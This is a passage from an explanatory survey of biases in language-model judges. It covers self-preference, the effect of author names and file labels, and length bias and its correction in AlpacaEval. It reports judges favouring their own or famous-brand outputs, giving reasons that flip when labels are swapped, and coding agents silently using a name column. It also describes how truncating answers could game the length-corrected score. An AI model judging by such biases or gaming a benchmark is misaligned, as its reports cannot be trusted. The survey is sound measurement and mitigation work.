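where $s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the first answer in the brackets, averaged over both orders. If several models gave worse answers, the researchers average over them.

They applied the test to reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On tasks without a checkable answer, other models decided which answer was worse. AlpacaEval, in the table, is a set of open-ended instructions. A positive difference means the judge favoured its own worse answers over other models'.

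| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own worse answer | Difference from proxies, in points | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
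| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 50.0% | −19.8 | 173 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The figure matches the plain average of the reductions in self-preference for 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out the four with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured the proxies' worse answers over its own. Counting those as 100% lowers the average only to about 85%.

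This is a serious problem for the earlier measurements, because a judge that gives 40% to any wrong answer is a poor judge but isn't favouring itself. Explaining before the verdict didn't reliably help either, and sometimes increased the Qwen models' self-preference.

The negative results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which seem to overturn the original finding, are less solid than the rest. GPT-4's proxies were much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-3.5's included Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers matched the summaries only by whether they lost to the same reference. A proxy's summary could therefore lose narrowly while GPT-4's lost badly, and GPT-4 would be right to prefer the proxy's. Only GPT-5 judged which summaries lost. Judges with higher win rates generally had proxies with higher win rates, but that doesn't guarantee equal quality on these particular summaries.

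The test may also remove more than uncertainty, because it subtracts any preference the judge would show equally for another model's worse answer. If judges prefer familiar text and the proxies write in a similar way, the test subtracts part of that preference too. Excluding proxies from the judge's own family changed little, but models from different companies can also resemble one another.

Some self-preference remains. It is largest for some of the strongest judges in the study, such as Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, but these judges make so few mistakes that the estimates rest on 50 or 60 examples. Roytburg and colleagues argue that most of the earlier figures reflected something else as well as self-preference.

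### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a large effect in a test that also compares how a judge treats its own mistakes with how it treats other models' mistakes. The judge decided whether a single answer met a single criterion, and a program determined the correct decision. In IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, a criterion might forbid commas. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass.

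The measure of self-preference is the share of a model's own failures that it wrongly passes, divided by the same share for failures by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 (38%) of its own 337 failed tests but only about 2% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a strong bias in the few verdicts a judge gives on its own failures.

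Part of this ratio comes from difficulty, because strong models make subtler mistakes. The researchers therefore also used only those tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed:

| Model compared with GPT-5 | Ratio on all failures | Ratio on tests both models failed | Tests both failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 | 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 209 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.1 | 12.3 | 247 |

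The intervals are wide, but all lie well above 1. Uncertainty about hard questions can't easily explain this, because GPT-5 caught the other model's failures on the same tests. But if GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code, it could misread it again as a judge, and its own code would look correct. That would inflate its score just as much as favouritism would.

The effect was much weaker on IFEval. Eleven of twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the researchers count only two ratios as statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, based on seven failures wrongly marked as passes.

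Pombal and colleagues also tested the two proposed mechanisms on nine open judges. To test familiarity, they compared a judge's own answers with other answers of similarly low perplexity. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On IFEval it was 0.94, and the interval included 1. Perplexity therefore doesn't explain all of the effect on code.

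To test recognition, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written an answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference was much smaller on IFEval, where the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09. The LiveCodeBench result fits the explanation that recognition causes preference, but a judge could also be more willing to claim an answer because it looks correct.

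### Judges that favour others

Not every judge favours its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. They recorded how often each judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation and, as a baseline, how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

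| Judge | Picked its own answer twice | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others', and three showed no clear preference. The task matters, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own failures on LiveCodeBench, with a ratio of 1.78.

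The baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one. A consistent judge must pick one of the two, whatever style it favors, so the baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts. It does correct for position bias. If many judges favor the format of LongCat's answers, LongCat's score will be too high, and Claude's negative score could likewise reflect a format that few judges favor.

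### What happens when the judge sees the names

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from the appeal of a popular style by comparing how several judges ranked the same answer. Eight current models answered 620 questions that physicians had asked at work, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. The researchers measured self-preference as the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A positive result means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the others did. A popular style does not raise this score, because the other judges like it too.

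All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 randomly chosen questions with the author's name on every answer. The last two columns use only those questions.

| Judge | All questions, names hidden | 200 questions, names hidden | 200 questions, names shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 2.98 | 2.90 |
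| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 2.26 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

Showing the names reduced the average by 0.094 places, or about 8%. Hiding them therefore doesn't protect against this bias, although it still prevents a judge from following a false label or a famous name. The result agrees with the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries, where correct labels barely changed the scores. Both studies used true names, so they don't show what a false name would do.

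GPT-5.6 Sol's preference is hard to dismiss as noise. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The small positive results for the two Qwen models are less convincing. The other judges put the Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so any randomness in a Qwen model's own ranking would tend to move its answers up. Physicians haven't finished rating the answers, and Sol may have noticed merits the other judges missed.

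A judge can prefer its own answers even when it gives them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. It marked harshly overall, and other models' answers more harshly than its own. Comparing only the judges' scores would therefore have wrongly suggested that Terra was biased against itself.

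Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say that this can't separate a preference for one's own answer from a preference for the family's, because the average includes both. The two averages together do allow a rough estimate. Let $a$ be the advantage that an answer gets from its own model, and $b$ the advantage it gets from the other model in the family, both measured against the six judges outside the family. The other family member is one of the seven judges in the first comparison, so

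$$a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{a+b}{2} = 1.27$$

which gives $a \approx 1.39$ and $b \approx 1.16$. On average, then, a judge favoured its sibling's answers almost as much as its own. This fits a shared taste or style better than recognition of the judge's own text, and it means that replacing a judge with another model from the same family would remove little of the bias.

A panel of judges from different families reduces self-preference more. When Pombal and colleagues had five such judges vote on GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2. GPT-5 was one of the five, and the judges shared some mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

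## Judges shown false source labels

When a prompt names the true author of an answer, a researcher can't tell whether the judge followed the name or the writing style, because both point to the same model. False labels make it possible to separate the two. The test with summaries by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed that swapping the labels can reverse a preference, but GPT-4 may have preferred the summary with its own name only because it was the strongest model in the test. Three later experiments also kept the text the same and changed the stated author, and two of them tried to separate self-preference from reputation.

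### Blog posts under three names

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts on the same ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts, including its own. It voted for the best post on each title, and it also rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The researchers repeated this with four sets of labels:

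| Condition | ChatGPT's post | Gemini's post | Claude's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | none | none | none |
| True labels | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" | "Claude" |
| First exchange | "Gemini" | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" |
| Second exchange | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" |

Across the three labelled conditions, each post carried each name once. When Claude was the judge, its own posts won 46.7% of the votes without labels, 60% when labelled as Claude's, 54.2% when labelled as ChatGPT's and 18.5% when labelled as Gemini's. Compared with their share under Claude's name, the posts' share was only about 6 points lower under ChatGPT's name but about 40 points lower under Gemini's.

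Gemini's own name reduced its votes for its own posts even more. It gave them 45.3% of its votes without labels, 11.3% under correct labels and 51.4% under Claude's name. ChatGPT's votes for its own posts fell by 5.3 points under the true label and by 24.2 points under Gemini's name. Saraf and colleagues write that judges in the first exchange consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own, but in that exchange Gemini favoured posts under Claude's name and Claude favoured posts under ChatGPT's. Reputation explains the results better, since all three judges gave posts more votes under Claude's name and fewer under Gemini's.

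The researchers report shifts in votes of up to 50 percentage points, although the largest change they detail is the 41.5 points that Claude's posts lost when they were labelled "Gemini" instead of "Claude". The ratings moved by at most 12 points out of 100. Part of this difference comes from how voting works. Each vote goes to only one post, so a slightly higher opinion of one post can decide it, and any votes a post gains are lost by another. In the second exchange, Claude's post was labelled "Gemini" while ChatGPT's was labelled "Claude", so the 41.5 points reflect both a penalty for Claude's post and a bonus for ChatGPT's.

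The study also used only ten titles and gives no confidence intervals. The researchers don't mention varying the order of the posts, though a fixed order couldn't explain changes between the label conditions. A more serious problem is that each post kept the style of the model that wrote it, so a judge may have recognised its own writing under a false label.

### "Your own" against "another language model"

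Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both writing style and model names. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a story, and did so 30 times. The judges then rated the selections. Every model chose from the same sentences, so the selections did not differ in writing style, but each model's choices still formed a pattern. A simple program that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified which model had made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

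In the first experiment the judges saw no labels. They rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average, but some models had made better selections. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for each judge's severity, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The judges' own selections then had an advantage of 0.003 points. With all ten judges the advantage was 0.18 points, which was no longer significant once the analysis allowed self-preference to vary between judges.

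The second experiment added the labels. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated each selection by itself, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Crossing the two true sources with the two labels gives four conditions, with these average scores:

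| True source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The judges gave about 4.9 to whatever carried their own label and about 4.5 to the rest, whoever had made it. To test this, the researchers used the regression

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L L + \beta_A A + \beta_{LA} L A + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selection}}$$

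where $L$ is 1 if the label names the judge as the source and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is 1 if the judge really was the source. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for harsher judges and better selections. The estimates match the differences between the cells of the table:

- $\beta_L = 4.91 - 4.48 = 0.43$ is the effect of the label on another model's selection.
- $\beta_A = 4.50 - 4.48 = 0.02$ is the effect of the true source when the label names another model.
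- $\beta_{LA} = (4.92 - 4.50) - (4.91 - 4.48) = -0.01$ is the extra effect of the label when it is true.

Only $\beta_L$ differed significantly from zero. $\beta_A$ was tiny partly because the researchers had matched the selections on the judges' own scores. The nonsignificant $\beta_{LA}$ is more informative, because it means that a false label had as much effect as a true one.

A gap between two labels could come from a bonus for the judge's own work, a penalty for others' work, or both. The table shows how far each judge's average moved from its unlabelled scores:

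| Judge | "Your own" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

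All ten judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Six of them scored it above the unlabelled baseline with the first label and below it with the second. Averaged over the ten, the label "your own" added 0.15 points and the other label subtracted 0.28, so the penalty makes up about two thirds of the gap. This split is less certain than the gap itself, because judges also read in the labelled prompts, but not in the unlabelled one, that a model had chosen the ingredients as the most useful for a story.

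These labels remove the influence of any particular company's reputation, but perhaps not the influence of reputation altogether. A strong model might treat "another language model" as an average one and its own work as probably better.

The bias also depends on the criterion. In a follow-up, the ten judges rated 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, which a general preference for their own work would not explain.

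### Shuffled names in a grading file

In both studies the researchers showed the judge the label directly, but in practice a judge may come across it by accident. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with coding agents, which are models that can open and write files. They gave each agent a spreadsheet with ten questions, four answers per question, and a column naming the model behind each answer. The agent had to write a second file with the best answer to each question.

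Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but for every question the researchers randomly assigned them the names claude-opus-3, claude-haiku-3.5, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini. The answers differed in quality, and one proof stated a theorem and then declared it false. But a good answer was equally likely to get any of the names, so an unbiased agent would pick each name 25% of the time.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each graded 2,500 everyday instructions from the Alpaca set and 2,500 mathematical proofs from the ProofNet set. Both picked the names of the stronger models more often than those of the weaker ones. On the everyday instructions, each also preferred its own company's flagship. Claude Code favoured Claude Opus 3 over GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse. On the proofs, Claude Code picked "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and "gpt-4o" 26%, while Codex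 treated those two names equally.

If these shares reflect a fixed effect of each name, a proof labeled "claude-opus-3" would beat an equally good proof labeled "gpt-4o" about 59% of the time. That is enough to distort a close comparison but not to hide a large difference in quality.

Each agent might prefer its own company's model name because it thinks that model is better, which would be the same shortcut as preferring a stronger model's name. Betley and colleagues checked this by asking the two underlying models how well each named model would do. For everyday instructions, Claude rated Opus 3 below GPT-4o but picked Opus 3's name more often, and GPT-5.4 rated Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o but picked GPT-4o's name more often. The models' stated beliefs about ability therefore don't fully explain their picks.

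The evidence that agents favour their own company's models is still modest. A third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, favoured the Anthropic names on both sets despite having no tie to Anthropic, so Claude Code's preference may partly be one that other models share. Codex's preference is harder to explain that way, but Codex showed no preference between the two flagships on the proofs.

The researchers had another model check the messages shown to the user in 1,500 grading runs, and it found no mention of possible label bias or of using the names to decide. In one run, Codex wrote that it had "picked the strongest proofs". The check did not cover the agents' hidden reasoning or tool calls, so some agents may have considered the names there.

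### Asking for fairness and removing the column

Betley and colleagues then tried two instructions on the Alpaca questions. One told the agent to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". The other told it to load only the question and answer columns.

| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | biased | biased |
| Load the columns that a fair assessment needs | unbiased | biased |
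| Load only the question and answer columns | unbiased | unbiased |

The first instruction lets the agent decide whether the names belong in a fair assessment, while the second excludes them, so an agent that obeys it never reads them. Asking a judge to ignore something it has already seen is a different kind of remedy, and it did little against position bias.

The strict instruction still depends on the agent obeying it. An agent with the full file could open the other column, perhaps just to see how the file is organised. Deleting the column before the agent receives the file is safer and takes one line of code.

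File names can give away the author too. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents for writing quality under names such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". Popov had written all four documents, so no judge could recognise its own style. Each judge scored every combination of document and file name 152 times, which makes even small effects measurable.

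On average the effects were about 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10, but these averages hide much larger ones. The table shows how much higher Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a document with "Claude" in its file name than with "ChatGPT" or "Gemini":

| Document | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Exam answer in economics | +0.75 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 |
| Article on Welsh junior chess | −0.49 |
| Part of a popular book | −0.56 |
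| Average | −0.10 |

The file name could raise or lower an individual author's score by more than half a point, though a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that Claude was slightly modest. Four documents are too few to show what causes the differences, but a second study with 90 model-written texts confirmed that the effects depend on the document. Only about 18% of the variation due to labels was the same across texts for Claude, compared with a little over 60% for the other two judges.

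### Labels that name only a human or an AI

Many platforms label a text as written by a person or an AI without naming the model. In some tests, these labels hardly affect a judge's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on social and political subjects. Each model rated every statement with no source and with each of nine sources.

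Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 percentage points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok's by 0.34. It raised o3-mini's by 0.60, but attributing the statement to "a person" raised it by 0.67, so the two labels had nearly the same effect on o3-mini. Average agreement without a source was above 90%, which left much more room for a label to lower it than to raise it.

A more specific human label had a much larger effect. When the source was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the person was from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was judging whether the statement suited its supposed author instead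 of assessing the argument. A small difference between the "human" and "LLM" labels therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores sources in general.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, also found that source labels had little effect on models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, and no two labels produced clearly different scores. Labels swayed people much more. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of the fallacious comments 2.40 without a label, 2.53 when the comments were labelled as written by an AI and 3.35 when they were labelled as written by a human.

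On literary style the result was the opposite. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then chose the version that better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's:

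| Who chose | No labels | True labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. All 13 models favoured the version labelled as human. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the strongest bias, but even the least biased model, Llama 4 Maverick, was swayed more than people. The plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" produced a similar effect, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

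One exercise bans the letter "e". GPT-4's version contained nine e's, while the translation had none. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it was labeled correctly and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. GPT-4o mini wrongly praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the false label, though only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

The models also changed their reasons. In a larger test with 14 models as both writers and judges, Haverals and Martin compared the explanations that a judge gave for the same two texts before and after the labels were swapped. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the style, the argument switched to the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so these may be justifications rather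 than the actual reasons for the choice. A reader can't use them to detect the bias, because each one sounds reasonable by itself.

The form of the answer explains part of the contrast between these studies. Germani and Spitale collected ratings, as did Nahar and colleagues, while Haverals and Martin forced a choice, and a slight shift in opinion can decide a choice between two texts that seem equally good. The blog posts showed the same difference between ratings and choices within one study. The task probably matters too, because a fallacy is a fairly definite error, whereas a reader can call the same Cockney spelling authentic or overdone. The banned letter seems to be an exception, but language models are poor at counting letters, so the rule may have given the judges little basis for a decision.

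### A higher rating without more lenient correction

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested whether models rate an answer more highly when told they wrote it, and whether they also leave more of its mistakes in place. They gave each model a proposed answer, described it as the model's own, another model's or anonymous, and asked for either a rating or a final answer.

Across 40 model versions, models scored the same answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). Chae and colleagues found an effect four times as large, also on a seven-point scale. Their judges rated story ideas, on which opinions can reasonably differ, while most of the answers in the 40-version comparison were either right or wrong.

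The rating effect didn't appear in corrections. In the main comparison, all 34 eligible versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. This is weak evidence, because a test that every version passes can't reveal a difference. Satla and Nagaraj therefore also used 60 public reasoning questions, on which the models made mistakes. In the largest group, of 18 versions, the rate of correct final answers after a wrong proposal was 0.11 percentage points higher under the "own" label, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45. Two smaller groups showed no clear difference either.

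The same 18 versions corrected mistakes labelled as their own 1.43 points less often than mistakes in anonymous answers, and the interval only just excludes zero. Labels may therefore slightly affect correction, but a shift in ratings is a poor guide to the size of that effect. Someone who uses a judge to revise answers should measure the revisions directly.

### When to hide, exchange or shuffle the labels

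For ordinary grading, the best choice is to hide the source. This takes no extra calls, and a name that isn't shown can't affect the grade. The researcher should remove the names from the prompt, the file names and any columns an agent could open, and then search the answers for places where a model names itself. Hiding the names doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own style.

Swapping the labels is useful when the judge has to see them, for example in a system that displays the author. With two sources, the researcher has the judge compare each pair under both label arrangements and averages the results. With three sources, the three arrangements used by Saraf and colleagues are enough, because each text carries each name once. In the literary experiment, the models averaged 47.0% across true and swapped labels, and people averaged 54.7%, close to their results of 49.4% and 55.3% without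 labels.

This average isn't always a good substitute for a blind score. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average over the two labels was 0.27 points above its unlabelled score, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's was 0.20 points below. Differences of this size could move a text across a fixed pass mark. Swapping the labels also doesn't fully cancel the bias if labels of any kind help one text more than the other, which Popov's results make plausible.

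Shuffling means giving each text a random name and judging it once. Suppose a judge prefers the text of answer $x$ to that of answer $y$ by 0.2 in log-odds, and one of the two names adds 0.35 in favor of whichever text carries it. That is about the effect of "claude-opus-3" relative to "gpt-4o" on the proofs.

| Labels | Probability that $x$ wins |
|---|---|
| Hidden | 55% |
| Favoured name on $x$ | 63% |
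| Favoured name on $y$ | 46% |
| Shuffled, average over many questions | 55% |

Shuffling the source labels, like randomizing positions, cancels the bias only on average, and half of the verdicts are still biased towards the worse answer. Hiding the labels gives the same average with the same number of calls and avoids this bias, so a researcher who only wants verdicts has no reason to shuffle the labels.

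Shuffling the names lets researchers measure the judge's bias without knowing which answers are better. Random names have no connection with quality, so a name that wins too often must be influencing the judge. With 2,500 questions and four names, chance would move a name's share of wins by only about 0.9 points, so the 37% for "claude-opus-3" is far too high to be luck.

A team could run a small test with shuffled source names to see whether its judge reacts to them, then hide the names for the real evaluation. The test should present the names as the real system would. When Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score one document, the label "Claude" raised the score by 0.69 points when the text was in the prompt but lowered it by 0.28 when the judge opened the text as an uploaded file.

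## Length in AlpacaEval: a bias that swapping does not remove

A judge can also react to features of the answer itself, such as its length. Zheng and colleagues call a judge's tendency to favour longer answers, even when shorter ones are clearer, better or more accurate, verbosity bias. To test for it, they took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten, and had three judges compare the padded answer with the original answer.

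GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2 (8.7%). The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 23 answers are too few to estimate GPT-4's failure rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. GPT-4 wrote the extra lists, so the other judges may have preferred the padded answers partly for their wording.

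Swapping positions or labels can't correct this bias, because the extra list moves with the answer, so its effect is part of $d$ in the additive model. If a judge favors the padding enough to pick the padded answer in both orders, the tie rule records a clear win for that answer.

### A fixed baseline and a random order

GPT-4 rejected crude repetition but still rewarded length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users asked in an online demo of the Alpaca chatbot. The tested model answers each one, and a judge compares its answer with a fixed baseline model's. In version 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. It writes a single token as its verdict, and AlpacaEval uses the probability of that token instead of a plain win or loss. The average probability over all instructions is the tested model's win rate.

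AlpacaEval shows each pair once, in random order, so position bias cancels on average. Even if position decided 35% of the verdicts, as it did when GPT-4 compared near-identical answers in the MT-Bench study, the random order would add only about one percentage point of noise to a win rate.

Randomizing the order of the answers does not remove length bias. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much length mattered by adding a sentence to the instructions that asked the model either to give "as much detail as possible" or to be concise while still including all the necessary information. The table shows the win rates before and after a correction for length, which the next part explains.

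| Model | Concise answers, raw → corrected | Standard answers, raw → corrected | Detailed answers, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

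GPT-4 Turbo's standard win rate is 50% because its answers are compared with themselves. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for either concise or detailed answers, moved its raw win rate to 22.9% or 64.3%. Claude 2.1, normally far behind, scored 24.4% when it gave detailed answers, which put it ahead of the concise GPT-4 Turbo.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They can't observe that directly, so they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts and use it to make a prediction. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the log-odds that the model wins are

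$$\ln\frac{P(m)}{P(b)} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

- $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is the judge's reward for extra length. The function $\tanh$ levels off. It is 0.76 for an answer that is one standard deviation longer, 0.96 for two and nearly 1 for three, so each further increase in length matters less.
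- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ allows that difficulty to matter more for some models than for others.

All three terms change sign if the model and the baseline trade roles, so the two corrected win rates still add up to 100% and the baseline still gets 50% against itself.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the verdicts on all the models. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of earlier models. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's, $\phi$ is positive.

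The last step is to set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the predictions over the instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100\cdot\operatorname{mean}_x\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left((\theta_m-\theta_b)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)}}\right]$$

Suppose that on one instruction the strength term is −0.4, the difficulty term is 0.1 and $\phi$ is 1, and that the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, so the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.1 = 0.46 and the model has a 61% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.3 and the chance falls to 43%.

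Xu and colleagues showed that verdicts alone can't separate an answer's quality from a bonus for its length. The AlpacaEval regression assumes that each model has one general strength, rather than allowing quality to vary from answer to answer. It therefore attributes any remaining link between length and winning to the judge's preferences. If a model writes more on the subjects it knows best, the regression will treat some of the model's real quality as an effect of length, and the correction will remove it.

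If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the length term is nearly the same on every instruction, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's quality.

The correction can also be exploited. A developer could keep the answers that are good and about as long as the baseline's, and cut all the others to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's strength before it attributes them to length. This reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. The GPT-4 versions from 2023 that served as neither judge nor baseline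 got between 30% and 38% with their complete answers, so this trick would not have helped.

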